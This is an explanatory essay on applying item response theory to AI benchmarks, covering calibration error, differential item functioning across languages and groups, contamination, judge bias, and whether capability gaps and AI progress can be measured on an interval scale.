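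The same comparison includes two earlier methods, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025). tinyBenchmarks groups similar items and keeps about 100 per benchmark. metabench searches for stable subsets of items, and needed 133 items on WinoGrande to match ATLAS's result with 70. tinyBenchmarks had larger errors in ability than ATLAS on every benchmark, but this may not be the fairest test of tinyBenchmarks, because choosing representative items works better for estimating the percentage score than for estimating ability.

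The paper also reports RMSEA values between 364 and 647 for tinyBenchmarks, where anything above 0.1 counts as a poor fit. Values that large probably mean the calculation failed. tinyBenchmarks estimated up to 15 abilities per system from only 395 systems.

### The same answers in a different order

Ranks can also change when the items and answers stay the same and only the measurement model changes. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 systems to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their model adds a distance to the one-parameter model:

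ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − distance

Each system and each item has a position on a two-dimensional map, and a system does better on the items near it. The map grouped many items by their correct answer. In a task about following directions, for example, the 145 items whose answer is "No" lay apart from the 105 whose answer is "Yes".

Some systems evidently do better when the correct answer is a particular letter. Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight system, got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right on a task about humorous names. The first scored about 30 percentage points higher than the second on questions whose answer was A, but about 35 points lower on those whose answer was C. Reordering the options so that the correct answer moved from C to A on a tenth of the questions would have shifted the gap between the two systems by about 6.5 points, without changing what the questions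 asked.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much each system gained or lost from such tendencies, then calculated the scores with and without that part. Two systems whose totals differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. All the other estimates stayed fixed, so the moves depended entirely on whether the tendency counts as part of a system's ability. The two systems were practically tied to begin with, because 14 answers is 0.24 percentage points, less than half the standard error of a typical score on that many items.

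A ranking of systems can similarly reverse when items differ in discrimination. In this example, two systems take 100 items of difficulty 0, half with discrimination 0.5 and half with discrimination 2.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low-discrimination items solved, of 50 | 30 | 18 |
| High-discrimination items solved, of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Total solved | 50 | 48 |
| Ability, one-parameter model | 0.00 | −0.08 |
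| Ability, two-parameter model | −0.14 | 0.12 |

The two-parameter model gives each item in the second group four times as much weight, so Y overtakes X. Neither order is secure, because the gap of 0.26 under the two-parameter model has a standard error of 0.19.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, argue that highly discriminating items should get the extra weight. That is right if the analyst knows the discriminations, but estimating them can be difficult. When they ran mirt, a standard IRT program, on six benchmarks with 2,211 systems, it failed to reach a solution on four of the benchmarks. Another program, py-irt, was much less accurate than its competitors on simulated data. The choice of software may therefore affect a ranking too.

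### Scores near 100% and stronger systems

Scores near 0% or 100% fit a wide range of ECI values, as Epoch AI notes. In an example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the private version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

On that curve, a rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.6 ECI points, while a rise from 95% to 98% adds nearly 5. A few wrong answer keys could therefore change the ECI of the best systems far more than that of average ones. At 100% the curve gives no finite value, so the index is sensitive to how Epoch AI clips perfect scores, which is the problem Tim H raised.

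Ability estimates can also be wrong when a new system is much stronger than the systems used for calibration. Consider two hard items, one with discrimination 1 and difficulty 4, the other with discrimination 2 and difficulty 2. A system of ability 0 has a 1.8% chance of solving either. If all the calibration systems have abilities near 0, the two items will look the same in the calibration data. But a new system of ability 4 would solve the first item 50% of the time and the second 98% of the time. An analyst who confused the two kinds of item would badly misjudge the new system's ability, even though the calibration fitted all the earlier answers.

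Ho and colleagues suspect this kind of bias in their own data, where the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are. Filtering items can add to the problem. ATLAS discards items on which the calibration systems' results hardly vary, including any that none of the systems solved. Those unsolved items may be the only ones that could distinguish between stronger systems later.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* provides some evidence on the other side, reporting that its item parameters transferred "reasonably well" to newer systems and to families of systems left out of the calibration. But newer systems are not always much stronger, and many new entries on a leaderboard of open systems have average ability.

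### Calibrating with few systems

AI evaluators have a hundred systems or fewer to calibrate on, so their item parameters are less certain than those of large testing organisations. In the one-parameter model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is calculated in the same way as the standard error of an ability, except that P(1 − P) is summed over the systems that answered the item. The table gives the standard error of an item's difficulty when the systems' abilities are known and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

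| Calibration systems | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 2 | Item of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Errors in estimated item difficulty partly cancel out over a long test. With 100 items and independent errors of 0.22, they add only about 0.02 to the error in a system's estimated ability. Errors in estimated discrimination are a bigger problem, particularly in adaptive tests, which select the items with the highest discrimination estimates.

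If a bank has 5,000 items that all have a true discrimination of 1, and it is calibrated on 100 systems, each discrimination estimate has a standard error of about 0.26. The 40 highest estimates will average about 1.7 by chance. An adaptive test that picks those 40 items will give a standard error of about 0.18 for ability, although the true standard error is at least 0.32. With 3,000 calibration systems, the test would give about 0.28, which is much closer to 0.32. Real items differ in discrimination, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

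This is one reason to prefer a large calibration sample. Fluid Benchmarking, a 2025 adaptive method for testing language models during training, used 102 systems, while ATLAS used more than 3,000. The larger sample helps less if many of its systems are versions of the same few base systems.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same systems again reduces the noise in each system's results but does not add independent systems. They propose getting more information from each answer instead. When a language model has to choose an option immediately, it assigns a probability to every option. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and use the probability of the correct option as a fractional response.

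A system that assigns 0.6 to the correct option gives the analyst that 0.6 directly. A right or wrong answer gives only a 1 or a 0, and many repetitions would be necessary to learn that the success rate was 60%. To use both kinds of data together, Takayama and Shimizu choose the abilities and item parameters that minimise

the sum of W · ln(1 + exp(η)) − Y · η

over all pairs of systems and items. Here η is the log-odds of success in the two-parameter model, W is the number of responses, and Y is their total, whether they are fractions or whole numbers. With only right and wrong answers, this is the same as maximum likelihood.

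In simulations, adding systems with fractional responses improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding systems with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong answers to a precise set of fractional ones sometimes increased the error, because the method weights every response equally. Similarly, averaging a measurement that has an error of 1 with another that has an error of 3 gives an error of about 1.6, which is worse than the first measurement alone.

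The remedy depends on fractional and ordinary responses having the same expected value. The simulations assumed this, but it may not hold in real data. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with right-or-wrong answers, estimated abilities differed systematically between the two. Many commercial systems also don't provide their probabilities, and systems that reason before answering have no immediate probability to report, so fractional responses are least available for the leading systems, which people most want to compare.

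### Checking a benchmark by splitting it

Anyone with a table of right and wrong answers can test invariance on a benchmark by splitting the items into two halves, estimating each system's ability on both, and calculating

z = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates. Wright's study of law students used the same idea. If one ability explains the answers, z should have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 across systems, and only about one system in twenty should fall outside −2 to 2.

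In this example, each half has 100 items and every estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the difference has a standard error of 0.31.

| System | First half | Second half | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 3.2 |

The results for A and B are consistent with chance. C is probably better at something that the first half tests more heavily.

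Both halves need to be on the same scale, so the analyst should calibrate all the items together, preferably on systems outside the comparison. Errors in the item difficulties shift every system's difference by about the same amount, so they change the mean of z more than its spread. Estimating ability without a prior is also better, because a prior would make the two estimates agree too well.

How the analyst splits the items matters most. Two random halves contain the same mixture of skills, so their ability estimates will usually agree even if the benchmark measures several abilities. A random split is useful as a baseline, but the analyst should then split by something that might change the estimates, such as topic, difficulty, answer format, or whether the items were public before the systems were trained.

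The standard deviation of z is less certain when there are fewer systems. Its standard error is about 0.16 with 20 systems and 0.07 with 100, so a standard deviation of 1.2 could easily be due to chance with 20 systems but probably not with 100.

If z has a standard deviation of 1.5 when the analyst splits the items by topic, the ability estimates vary 50% more between topics than expected from their standard errors. An evaluator comparing two systems that each took a different half should multiply the standard error of the difference by 1.5, which raises it from 0.31 to about 0.47.

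## Do items behave the same way for every system?

Splitting a benchmark by topic can show that one system does unexpectedly well on some items. Sometimes the same items favour a whole group of systems, such as those trained mostly on English. If an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, it shows differential item functioning (DIF). The item then has a different difficulty for each group, so invariance fails.

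A group's lower success rate on an item isn't DIF by itself, because the group may be weaker overall. Thissen's *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* illustrates the difference with a spelling test that 1,000 American students took. Among students who were equally good at spelling overall, women misspelled "shrapnel" more often than men did, and men misspelled "velveteen" more often than women did.

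### Testing for DIF step by step

One common test compares item difficulties between two groups:

1. Calibrate the items separately on each group.
2. Choose some items as anchors, on the assumption that they have no DIF.
3. Use the anchors to put both sets of difficulties on one scale.
4. For each remaining item, divide the difference in difficulty by its standard error.
5. Correct for the number of items tested.

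Suppose each group has 100 systems, and the anchors are on average 0.4 harder on the second group's scale. The analyst subtracts 0.4 from all the second group's difficulties. The difference between an item's difficulty estimates in the two groups has a standard error of about 0.31.

| Item | Difficulty, group 1 | Difficulty, group 2 | Difference after alignment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
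| 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the item has no DIF. An analyst who tests 200 items without DIF and flags every p-value below 0.05 will raise about ten false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, here to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the items with the k smallest p-values.

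With five items the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Item 4 has the smallest p-value, which is well below its limit of 0.01. Item 2 has the second-smallest, 0.024, which is above its limit of 0.02, and the other three p-values are also above their limits. The analyst therefore flags only item 4. Its DIF is large. A system of ability 1 would solve the item 65% of the time if it were in the first group and 38% of the time if it were in the second.

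### The trouble with anchors

The procedure is circular because the analyst needs anchors without DIF to find the items with DIF, but has to know which items have DIF to choose the anchors. Suppose the two scales in the example already had the same zero, and the anchors really were 0.4 harder for the second group. The analyst would then subtract a real difference and underestimate every ability in the second group by 0.4. Item 4's true shift would be 1.5, not 1.1.

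Frederic Lord tried to avoid this circularity by checking the items for DIF twice. In 1977 he compared Black and White candidates on 85 items from the SAT, an American college admission test, and found significant differences on 46. He then re-estimated the candidates' abilities from the 32 items with the least sign of DIF, tested all 85 again, and found significant differences on 38. Such methods assume that the items that agree with each other are the sound ones. Thissen describes a more recent version that worked well in simulations until about half the items had DIF.

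Sometimes there is no majority of items free of DIF. Thissen describes a study of nine diagnostic criteria for borderline personality disorder. All nine showed DIF between adolescents and adults when measured against the average of the nine. Four, including emptiness, shifted towards higher ratings for adults, and the other five, including impulsivity, shifted towards higher ratings for adolescents. An analyst who used either set as anchors would call the other set biased. Thissen concludes that interpreting such results takes expert judgement as well as statistics.

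DIF that runs in the same direction through a whole test is even harder to find. Humphry and Montuoro (2021) explain why in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*. The one-parameter model matches each person's expected number of right answers to the actual number, so a group can do worse than expected on some items only if it does better than expected on others. A bias against a group on every item therefore looks like lower ability, as in Stout's example of a test that is harder for women throughout.

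Humphry and Montuoro recommend estimating ability from the whole test and then checking each group's results on subsets of items. Testers can also add new items that measure the same ability and use them as a reference. Either check can find a bias that affects only some of the items, but not one that affects all of them equally.

### The same questions in eleven languages

Translated benchmarks are a good place to look for DIF, because the same systems can take every version. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 systems on the 250 school maths problems in MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 systems on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. They split the MMLU questions into six subject areas, which made 53 slices across the two benchmarks, and calibrated each slice separately.

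Kendall's W measures agreement between languages and is 1 if the items have the same order in every language. The table also gives the average rank correlation between pairs of languages. The difficulties come from the one-parameter model and the other values from the three-parameter model.

| Item parameter | Kendall's W, maths | Average correlation, maths | Average correlation, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
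| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing floor | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An item that is hard in one language tends to be hard in another, but there are many exceptions. Item difficulties correlated more strongly between related languages. For maths items, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian, and 0.19 between French and Telugu.

An item's discrimination in one language barely predicts its discrimination in another, with a correlation of 0.10. Noisy estimates explain only part of this. When Dhar and colleagues randomly split the systems in half and calibrated each half in the same language, the two sets of discriminations correlated at about 0.62. By the usual formula for combining halves, calibrations on the full number of systems would correlate at about 0.76.

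To find the items responsible, they ran a DIF test against English. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, which left 187 maths problems to test. On average, 48% of these showed significant DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the language. For MMLU the average was 32%, raised by Swahili, which had DIF in 69% of the tested items, compared with 21% to 27% for the other five languages. Across both benchmarks, translation changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points on average for all tested items, and by about 38 points for those with significant DIF.

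Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability is in particular items and not in whole languages. The uneven shifts support the claim about items, but the claim about languages is less secure. Aligning the scales removes any difficulty that a translation adds to every item, so the test couldn't have detected a language-wide effect.

STEM had the highest share of items with DIF, at 45%, against 24% for the humanities. Evaluators should therefore check science items too, even though the paper says they survive translation better because their difficulty order was more stable than that of other subjects.

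What these results imply depends on which scores are compared. If two systems both answer the Swahili version, they face the same items, and a bad translation may hurt both. If one system scores lower in Swahili than in English, the Swahili questions may be harder, since translation seems to change the difficulty of many items, contrary to the assumption in *The Masked Advantage*. If one system took only the English version and another only the Swahili, an evaluator would have to separate language ability from translation effects before ranking them.

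A longer test reduces the effect of the shifts on ability estimates if they are independent and favour neither language overall. The shifts in the maths items averaged 1.14 in size, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Under those conditions, they would move an ability estimate by about 0.3 on a test of 20 items, but by about 0.09 on a test of 250.

Another weakness of short tests is that their results depend on how the items are chosen. Dhar and colleagues chose the more informative half of the items in one language, used that half to rank new systems, and compared the ranking with that from the full benchmark in another language. On MMLU the rank correlation was 0.88 when they chose items by difficulty alone, 0.78 with the two-parameter model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model. On the maths problems it was about 0.95 for all three models. An adaptive test that favours highly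 discriminating English items may therefore work less well in translation.

All the systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so item difficulties may behave differently for the leading ones.

### Familiarity with the test

Leaked items also cause DIF. Suppose a system of ability 0 takes 100 items of difficulty 0 and has memorised the answers to 20 of them. It gets those 20 right and about 40 of the others, so its estimated ability is 0.41. An equally able system that hasn't seen the items gets 50 right, so its estimated ability is 0. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that when training data contain test data, a benchmark score is a biased estimate of how well a system handles new problems.

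The effect of contamination probably depends on the type of answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes tests that require a written-out solution from tests with answers only a few tokens long. A system can answer a multiple-choice question by memorising one letter, but to reproduce a long solution it has to remember more and has more chances to make a mistake.

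A developer can also train a system on tasks like those in a benchmark without using any of its questions. This may make all the items easier by similar amounts, which is the kind of DIF that analysts can't detect from responses to the test alone. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) looked for this effect by comparing 53 older and newer systems on MMLU and GSM8K. Among systems trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every system the same additional training on each task, the lead disappeared. Much of the apparent progress per unit of computation therefore came from preparation for the test.

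In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this approach to 61 systems and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they fine-tuned every system on that benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 separately trained versions. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

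| | Without preparation | With equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of systems in opposite orders, ignoring ties | 24% | 12% |
| Average τ between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. With equal preparation, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance in scores. Some of the extra dimensions in ordinary benchmark data may therefore come from differences in training for particular tasks.

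The systems ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that wide makes any rankings agree more. It can't explain the increase, though, because both columns cover the same systems. Fine-tuning could have created some of the agreement by making the systems more alike. But Zhang and colleagues found that they could forecast a base system's scores after fine-tuning from how well it predicted text beforehand (a base system is one without instruction tuning), which suggests that much of the common order was already there.

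Supervised fine-tuning needs suitable training questions, and the choice affects the result. When Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths system on different training sets, its score on the maths benchmark MATH500 varied by over 16 percentage points. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and starts with one labelled example to teach the format. The system then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, and earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its attempts. Changing the labelled example moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 percentage point.

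Wang and Heckel also trained systems on half the questions and tested them on the other half, because training on the test questions sounds like cheating. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

They then used the method to compare a base system, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. When all the systems were given equal preparation, the gap nearly vanished, although versions trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. The fine-tuning seems to have mostly taught the systems how to take this kind of test.

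Equal preparation measures what a system can do after training, but a customer who uses the system as sold cares about what it can do now. That customer benefits from a developer's task-specific training if it carries over to the customer's own tasks. Equal preparation also requires evaluators to train the systems, which they usually can't do with the leading commercial ones.

Still, tuning every system before testing might improve developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmark competition as a game between developers. Under current practice the game has no Nash equilibrium, so at least one developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If evaluators tune every system before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks systems by their underlying quality.

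### People and AI systems on one scale

Differential item functioning (DIF) is extreme when people and AI systems take the same benchmarks. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. Many AI systems show the opposite pattern. A single ability scale can't reproduce both results, because whichever group has more of the ability should do better on both benchmarks.

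In 2026, researchers added nine human groups to a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The groups ranged from average adults to committees of experts and included two levels of high-school student. To fit everyone on one axis, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then built a version with four axes that kept all the benchmarks and used the multidimensional model in which several skills add up. They named each axis based on the benchmarks that depended most on it: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single axis did.

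But the data filled only 6% of the grid of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores for each test-taker. With so few scores, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of axes. The researchers added two assumptions:

- More expert human groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every skill. For example, a domain expert is never worse than a skilled generalist.
- Later releases in a family of AI systems tend to be better than earlier ones, by more if the gap between releases is longer. The data can overrule this.

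With only the first assumption, the runs still produced two different sets of axes. With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same four axes, but runs of a three-axis version still differed.

Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places, and they fitted the scores about equally well. The results below are from late August 2026.

| Axis | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
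| Fluid intelligence | Best AI systems probably above average people, below experts | Best AI systems still below average people |
| Agentic capabilities | Best AI systems about level with skilled generalists | Best AI systems close to passing every human group |

The result for science was more stable, with AI systems scoring higher than every human group. On GPQA Diamond, the best system scored 95% and domain experts 81%. The researchers noted that the science benchmarks reward broad recall, which is only part of doing science. People led on legacy question answering, but nobody had tested the leading systems on the old benchmarks that define that axis.

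Anyone who claims that an AI system has reached "human level" on such an index therefore needs to name the skill and the human group. For agentic work, that claim also depends on which solution the computer happened to find, and better human data would help more than a more complicated model.

### Settings and judges

An AI benchmark item includes the question, the prompt, the tools the system may use, the time or computation it may spend, and the grading method. Changing any of these conditions can change the item's difficulty, and can change it more for some systems than for others, as effort settings did on the Artificial Analysis index. Evaluators who don't fix these conditions have to decide what they are comparing. Epoch AI keeps only each system's best score on each benchmark, while the four-axis index treats each effort setting as a separate system.

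An AI judge is also part of the measuring instrument, so its preferences can affect the results. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compares two systems' answers in a conversation. The study added terms for the judge's preferences to a model that predicts the winner from the difference in the systems' abilities. The last column shows each effect as the chance of winning against an equally good answer.

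| Advantage | Effect on log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing second | 0.165 | 54% |
| Being longer by one standard deviation | 0.163 | 54% |
| Coming from the judge's own family of systems | 0.411 | 60% |

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove such effects if the design is unbalanced. In these data, an early Claude system appeared second far more often than first, while a Llama system usually appeared first. The rankings with and without the corrections had a τ of 0.80, so about one in ten pairs of systems changed order.

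Only the effect of length is well established. The reported interval for the position effect includes zero, and the family effect has no interval. Favouritism is also hard to separate from quality. If GPT-4 is the only judge and prefers OpenAI's answers, those answers may be better or GPT-4 may be biased, and the results would look the same either way. To tell which, an evaluator needs other judges, such as people, as a reference. Katoch and colleagues report that their corrections raised the systems from the judge's own provider the most, which is odd because removing favouritism should lower them.

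For judges who give marks instead of choosing a winner, Katoch and colleagues use the many-facet Rasch model. The log-odds of receiving mark k instead of k − 1 are

θ − δ − α − τₖ

where δ is the item's difficulty, α is the judge's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from mark k − 1 to mark k. A judge who is stricter by 0.5 has the same effect as an item that is harder by 0.5. If one judge marks every system, severity affects them all equally and the ranking survives. If different judges mark different systems, the evaluator has to estimate each judge's severity from answers that several judges have marked. Severity is the easier problem, because favouritism affects the ranking even when every system has the same judge.

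### Is invariance necessary?

The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argue that groups can be compared even when some items have DIF. Analysts could compare very few groups if every item had to be free of it. Robitzsch and Lüdtke regard DIF as an interaction between items and groups, and point out that averages still make sense when effects vary. A drug can have a meaningful average effect even though it helps some patients more than others. Likewise, one group can be better on average over a set of items even if its lead varies from item to item.

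Robitzsch and Lüdtke also argue that independence from the choice of items is irrelevant when everyone takes the same fixed test. Removing items with DIF may make a comparison worse, because it can narrow what the test measures, as deleting the geometry problems from a mathematics test would. An analyst who drops different items for different pairs of countries may compare Poland with Germany on one set of items and with Austria on another. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would remove an item only if non-statistical evidence showed that its DIF was unrelated to the intended ability.

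They suggest counting DIF as a source of uncertainty instead of eliminating it. If the shifts between two groups vary independently from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.5, DIF adds a standard error of 0.5/√n to the comparison on a test of n items, which is 0.05 with 100 items and 0.16 with 10.

This is a good defence of a leaderboard on which every system takes the same well-chosen items under the same conditions. But Robitzsch and Lüdtke's rule would still allow an evaluator to remove leaked items, since remembering an answer isn't part of mathematical ability.

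Their argument relies on a fixed test, so it is weaker when systems have taken different items. If one system took mostly items that favour its group and another took mostly items that don't, the shifts no longer average out in the same way for both. The evaluator needs invariance, or at least a good estimate of the shifts, to know how each system would have done on the other's items.

Thissen describes a more basic difficulty with psychological scales that researchers had translated from English into Mandarin. Experts chose the item that best represented each trait, and the researchers used it as the first anchor. They then added to the anchor every item that showed no DIF against it and repeated the test. Only one or two items failed on some scales, but almost every item failed on others, where the traits themselves didn't seem to exist in the same form in both cultures. The researchers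 could still have calculated an average difference on those scales, but it would not have compared the two groups on the same trait.

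## Can gaps between systems be compared, or only their order?

Suppose every item behaves the same way for every system, and three systems have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. An evaluator can then say that the third system is ahead of the second and the second is ahead of the first. But the systems' answers alone can't establish that the two gaps are equal.

### Stretching the scale

Moving the zero of the scale or changing its unit doesn't affect which of two gaps is larger. A more drastic change does. Replace every ability θ with ξ = exp(θ) and every difficulty b with ε = exp(b). The one-parameter model becomes

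P = ξ / (ξ + ε)

On the old scale, a system of ability 2 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 1. On the new one, the chance is 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7), which is also 73%. All the other predictions match too, so no set of answers could fit one scale better than the other. But on the new scale the three abilities are about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first.

The order of the systems hasn't changed. The same thing happens with any other increasing function, as long as the analyst applies it to both abilities and difficulties and rewrites the curve to match.

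Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that chess has both kinds of scale. Players can be compared by subtracting their Elo ratings or by dividing the Bradley–Terry strengths behind those ratings, so doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent.

### The case for equal units

The Rasch school answers this question with additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. Wright and two colleagues applied it to the Rasch model in 1979. The theory measures a gap between systems by the change of item that would cancel it. The table shows chances of success under the one-parameter model.

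| System's ability | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% |

The first system has a 73% chance of success on the easier item, and the second has the same chance on the harder item. The second system has an 88% chance on the easier item, as does the third on the harder item. Both gaps between systems therefore offset the same increase in difficulty, and an analyst can see this by comparing success rates, without assuming a logistic curve.

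The theory requires such trade-offs to be consistent. For any systems A, B and C and any items 1, 2 and 3, one condition is that if A does at least as well on item 2 as B does on item 1, and B does at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 2, then A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. If conditions like this hold over a rich enough set of systems and items, there is a scale on which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, and only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

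The data can show that the two gaps are equivalent, but not whether they are equal differences or equal ratios. The stretched scale passes the same tests, because on that scale the switch of items cancels equal ratios (2.7 to 7.4, and 7.4 to 20.1). Calling the gaps equal differences is therefore a convention, and "equal" then means equal in log-odds of success on these items.

The argument also fails when discriminations differ. If the harder item had a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1.5, switching to it would still cancel the first gap exactly. But the third system would succeed on it 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the second system on the easier item, so the switch would no longer cancel the second gap. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

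### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychometricians assume the traits they study are quantities when they should test that assumption. Fitting a Rasch model is a weak test if the items were selected because they fit the model.

Lewis recounts a difficulty that Michell raised. If items discriminated perfectly, a system would pass every item below its ability and fail every item above it. Ten such items could sort systems into eleven groups, but the answers would not show how far apart the groups were. Information about distance comes only from inconsistent answers near the threshold. If ability had equal units, it would be odd for them to disappear as items discriminated better.

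One can reply that a sharp threshold doesn't make an item better, because the item then yields only a yes or a no, whereas a success rate of 73% locates a system's ability more precisely. This reply works if the inconsistency reflects ability and isn't just noise. Evaluators can observe an AI system's inconsistency directly by asking the same question many times, but they also control some of it. A system set to always choose the likeliest next word will give nearly the same answer on each attempt, though its ability has hardly changed. The variation in a system's answers is therefore an unreliable basis for a unit.

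### Is AI progress speeding up?

People who say that AI progress is linear, or accelerating, are comparing gaps between scores. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, each 5-point rise roughly doubled the length of task a system could complete. At that rate, a linear rise of 14 points a year means task length grows exponentially, increasing sevenfold each year.

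Rescaling can turn any rising record of capability into a straight line. If we label each level of capability with the date the best system first reached it, progress is one year per year by construction. This scale still ranks the record-setting systems correctly, so their order alone can't show that progress is accelerating.

An abrupt change in the rate of progress is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Ho and colleagues found such a change in April 2024, when the yearly gain in capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, a speed-up of 1.95 times. A smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio of slopes fitted over several years on each side would still change. The finding is also tentative because the same detection method found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that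 contained none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and task length. The analysts first took the logarithm of task length. Without that step, steady doubling would have counted as acceleration. The fourth measure, an ability index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, rose linearly throughout. *WeirdML time horizons* converts success on WeirdML tasks into estimated hours of human work and finds a doubling every 4.8 months, from about 24 minutes in 2023 to 38 hours in February 2026. The two WeirdML results are consistent because the ability index is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon.

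Some gaps between systems can be measured in time, which requires only the systems' release dates and their order in capability. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranks between the systems that set the records in February and March, so it was about four to five and a half months behind the best systems. Rescaling capability doesn't change this lag as long as the systems stay in the same order, though errors in the capability estimates can.

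### Task length as an outside criterion

Outside evidence might show which scale to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task takes skilled people when a given system completes such tasks half the time. Ho and colleagues took the systems in METR's data, used about 60% of them to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of task length, and tested it on the rest. The resulting formula, in minutes, is

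task length = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log task length (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly accounted for less, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. One mathematics benchmark reached 0.97, but on only about ten systems.

| System | Capability | Predicted task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini, high effort | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
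| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | 3 hours |

In capability units, the second gap is slightly smaller than the first. In minutes, it is nearly six times as large.

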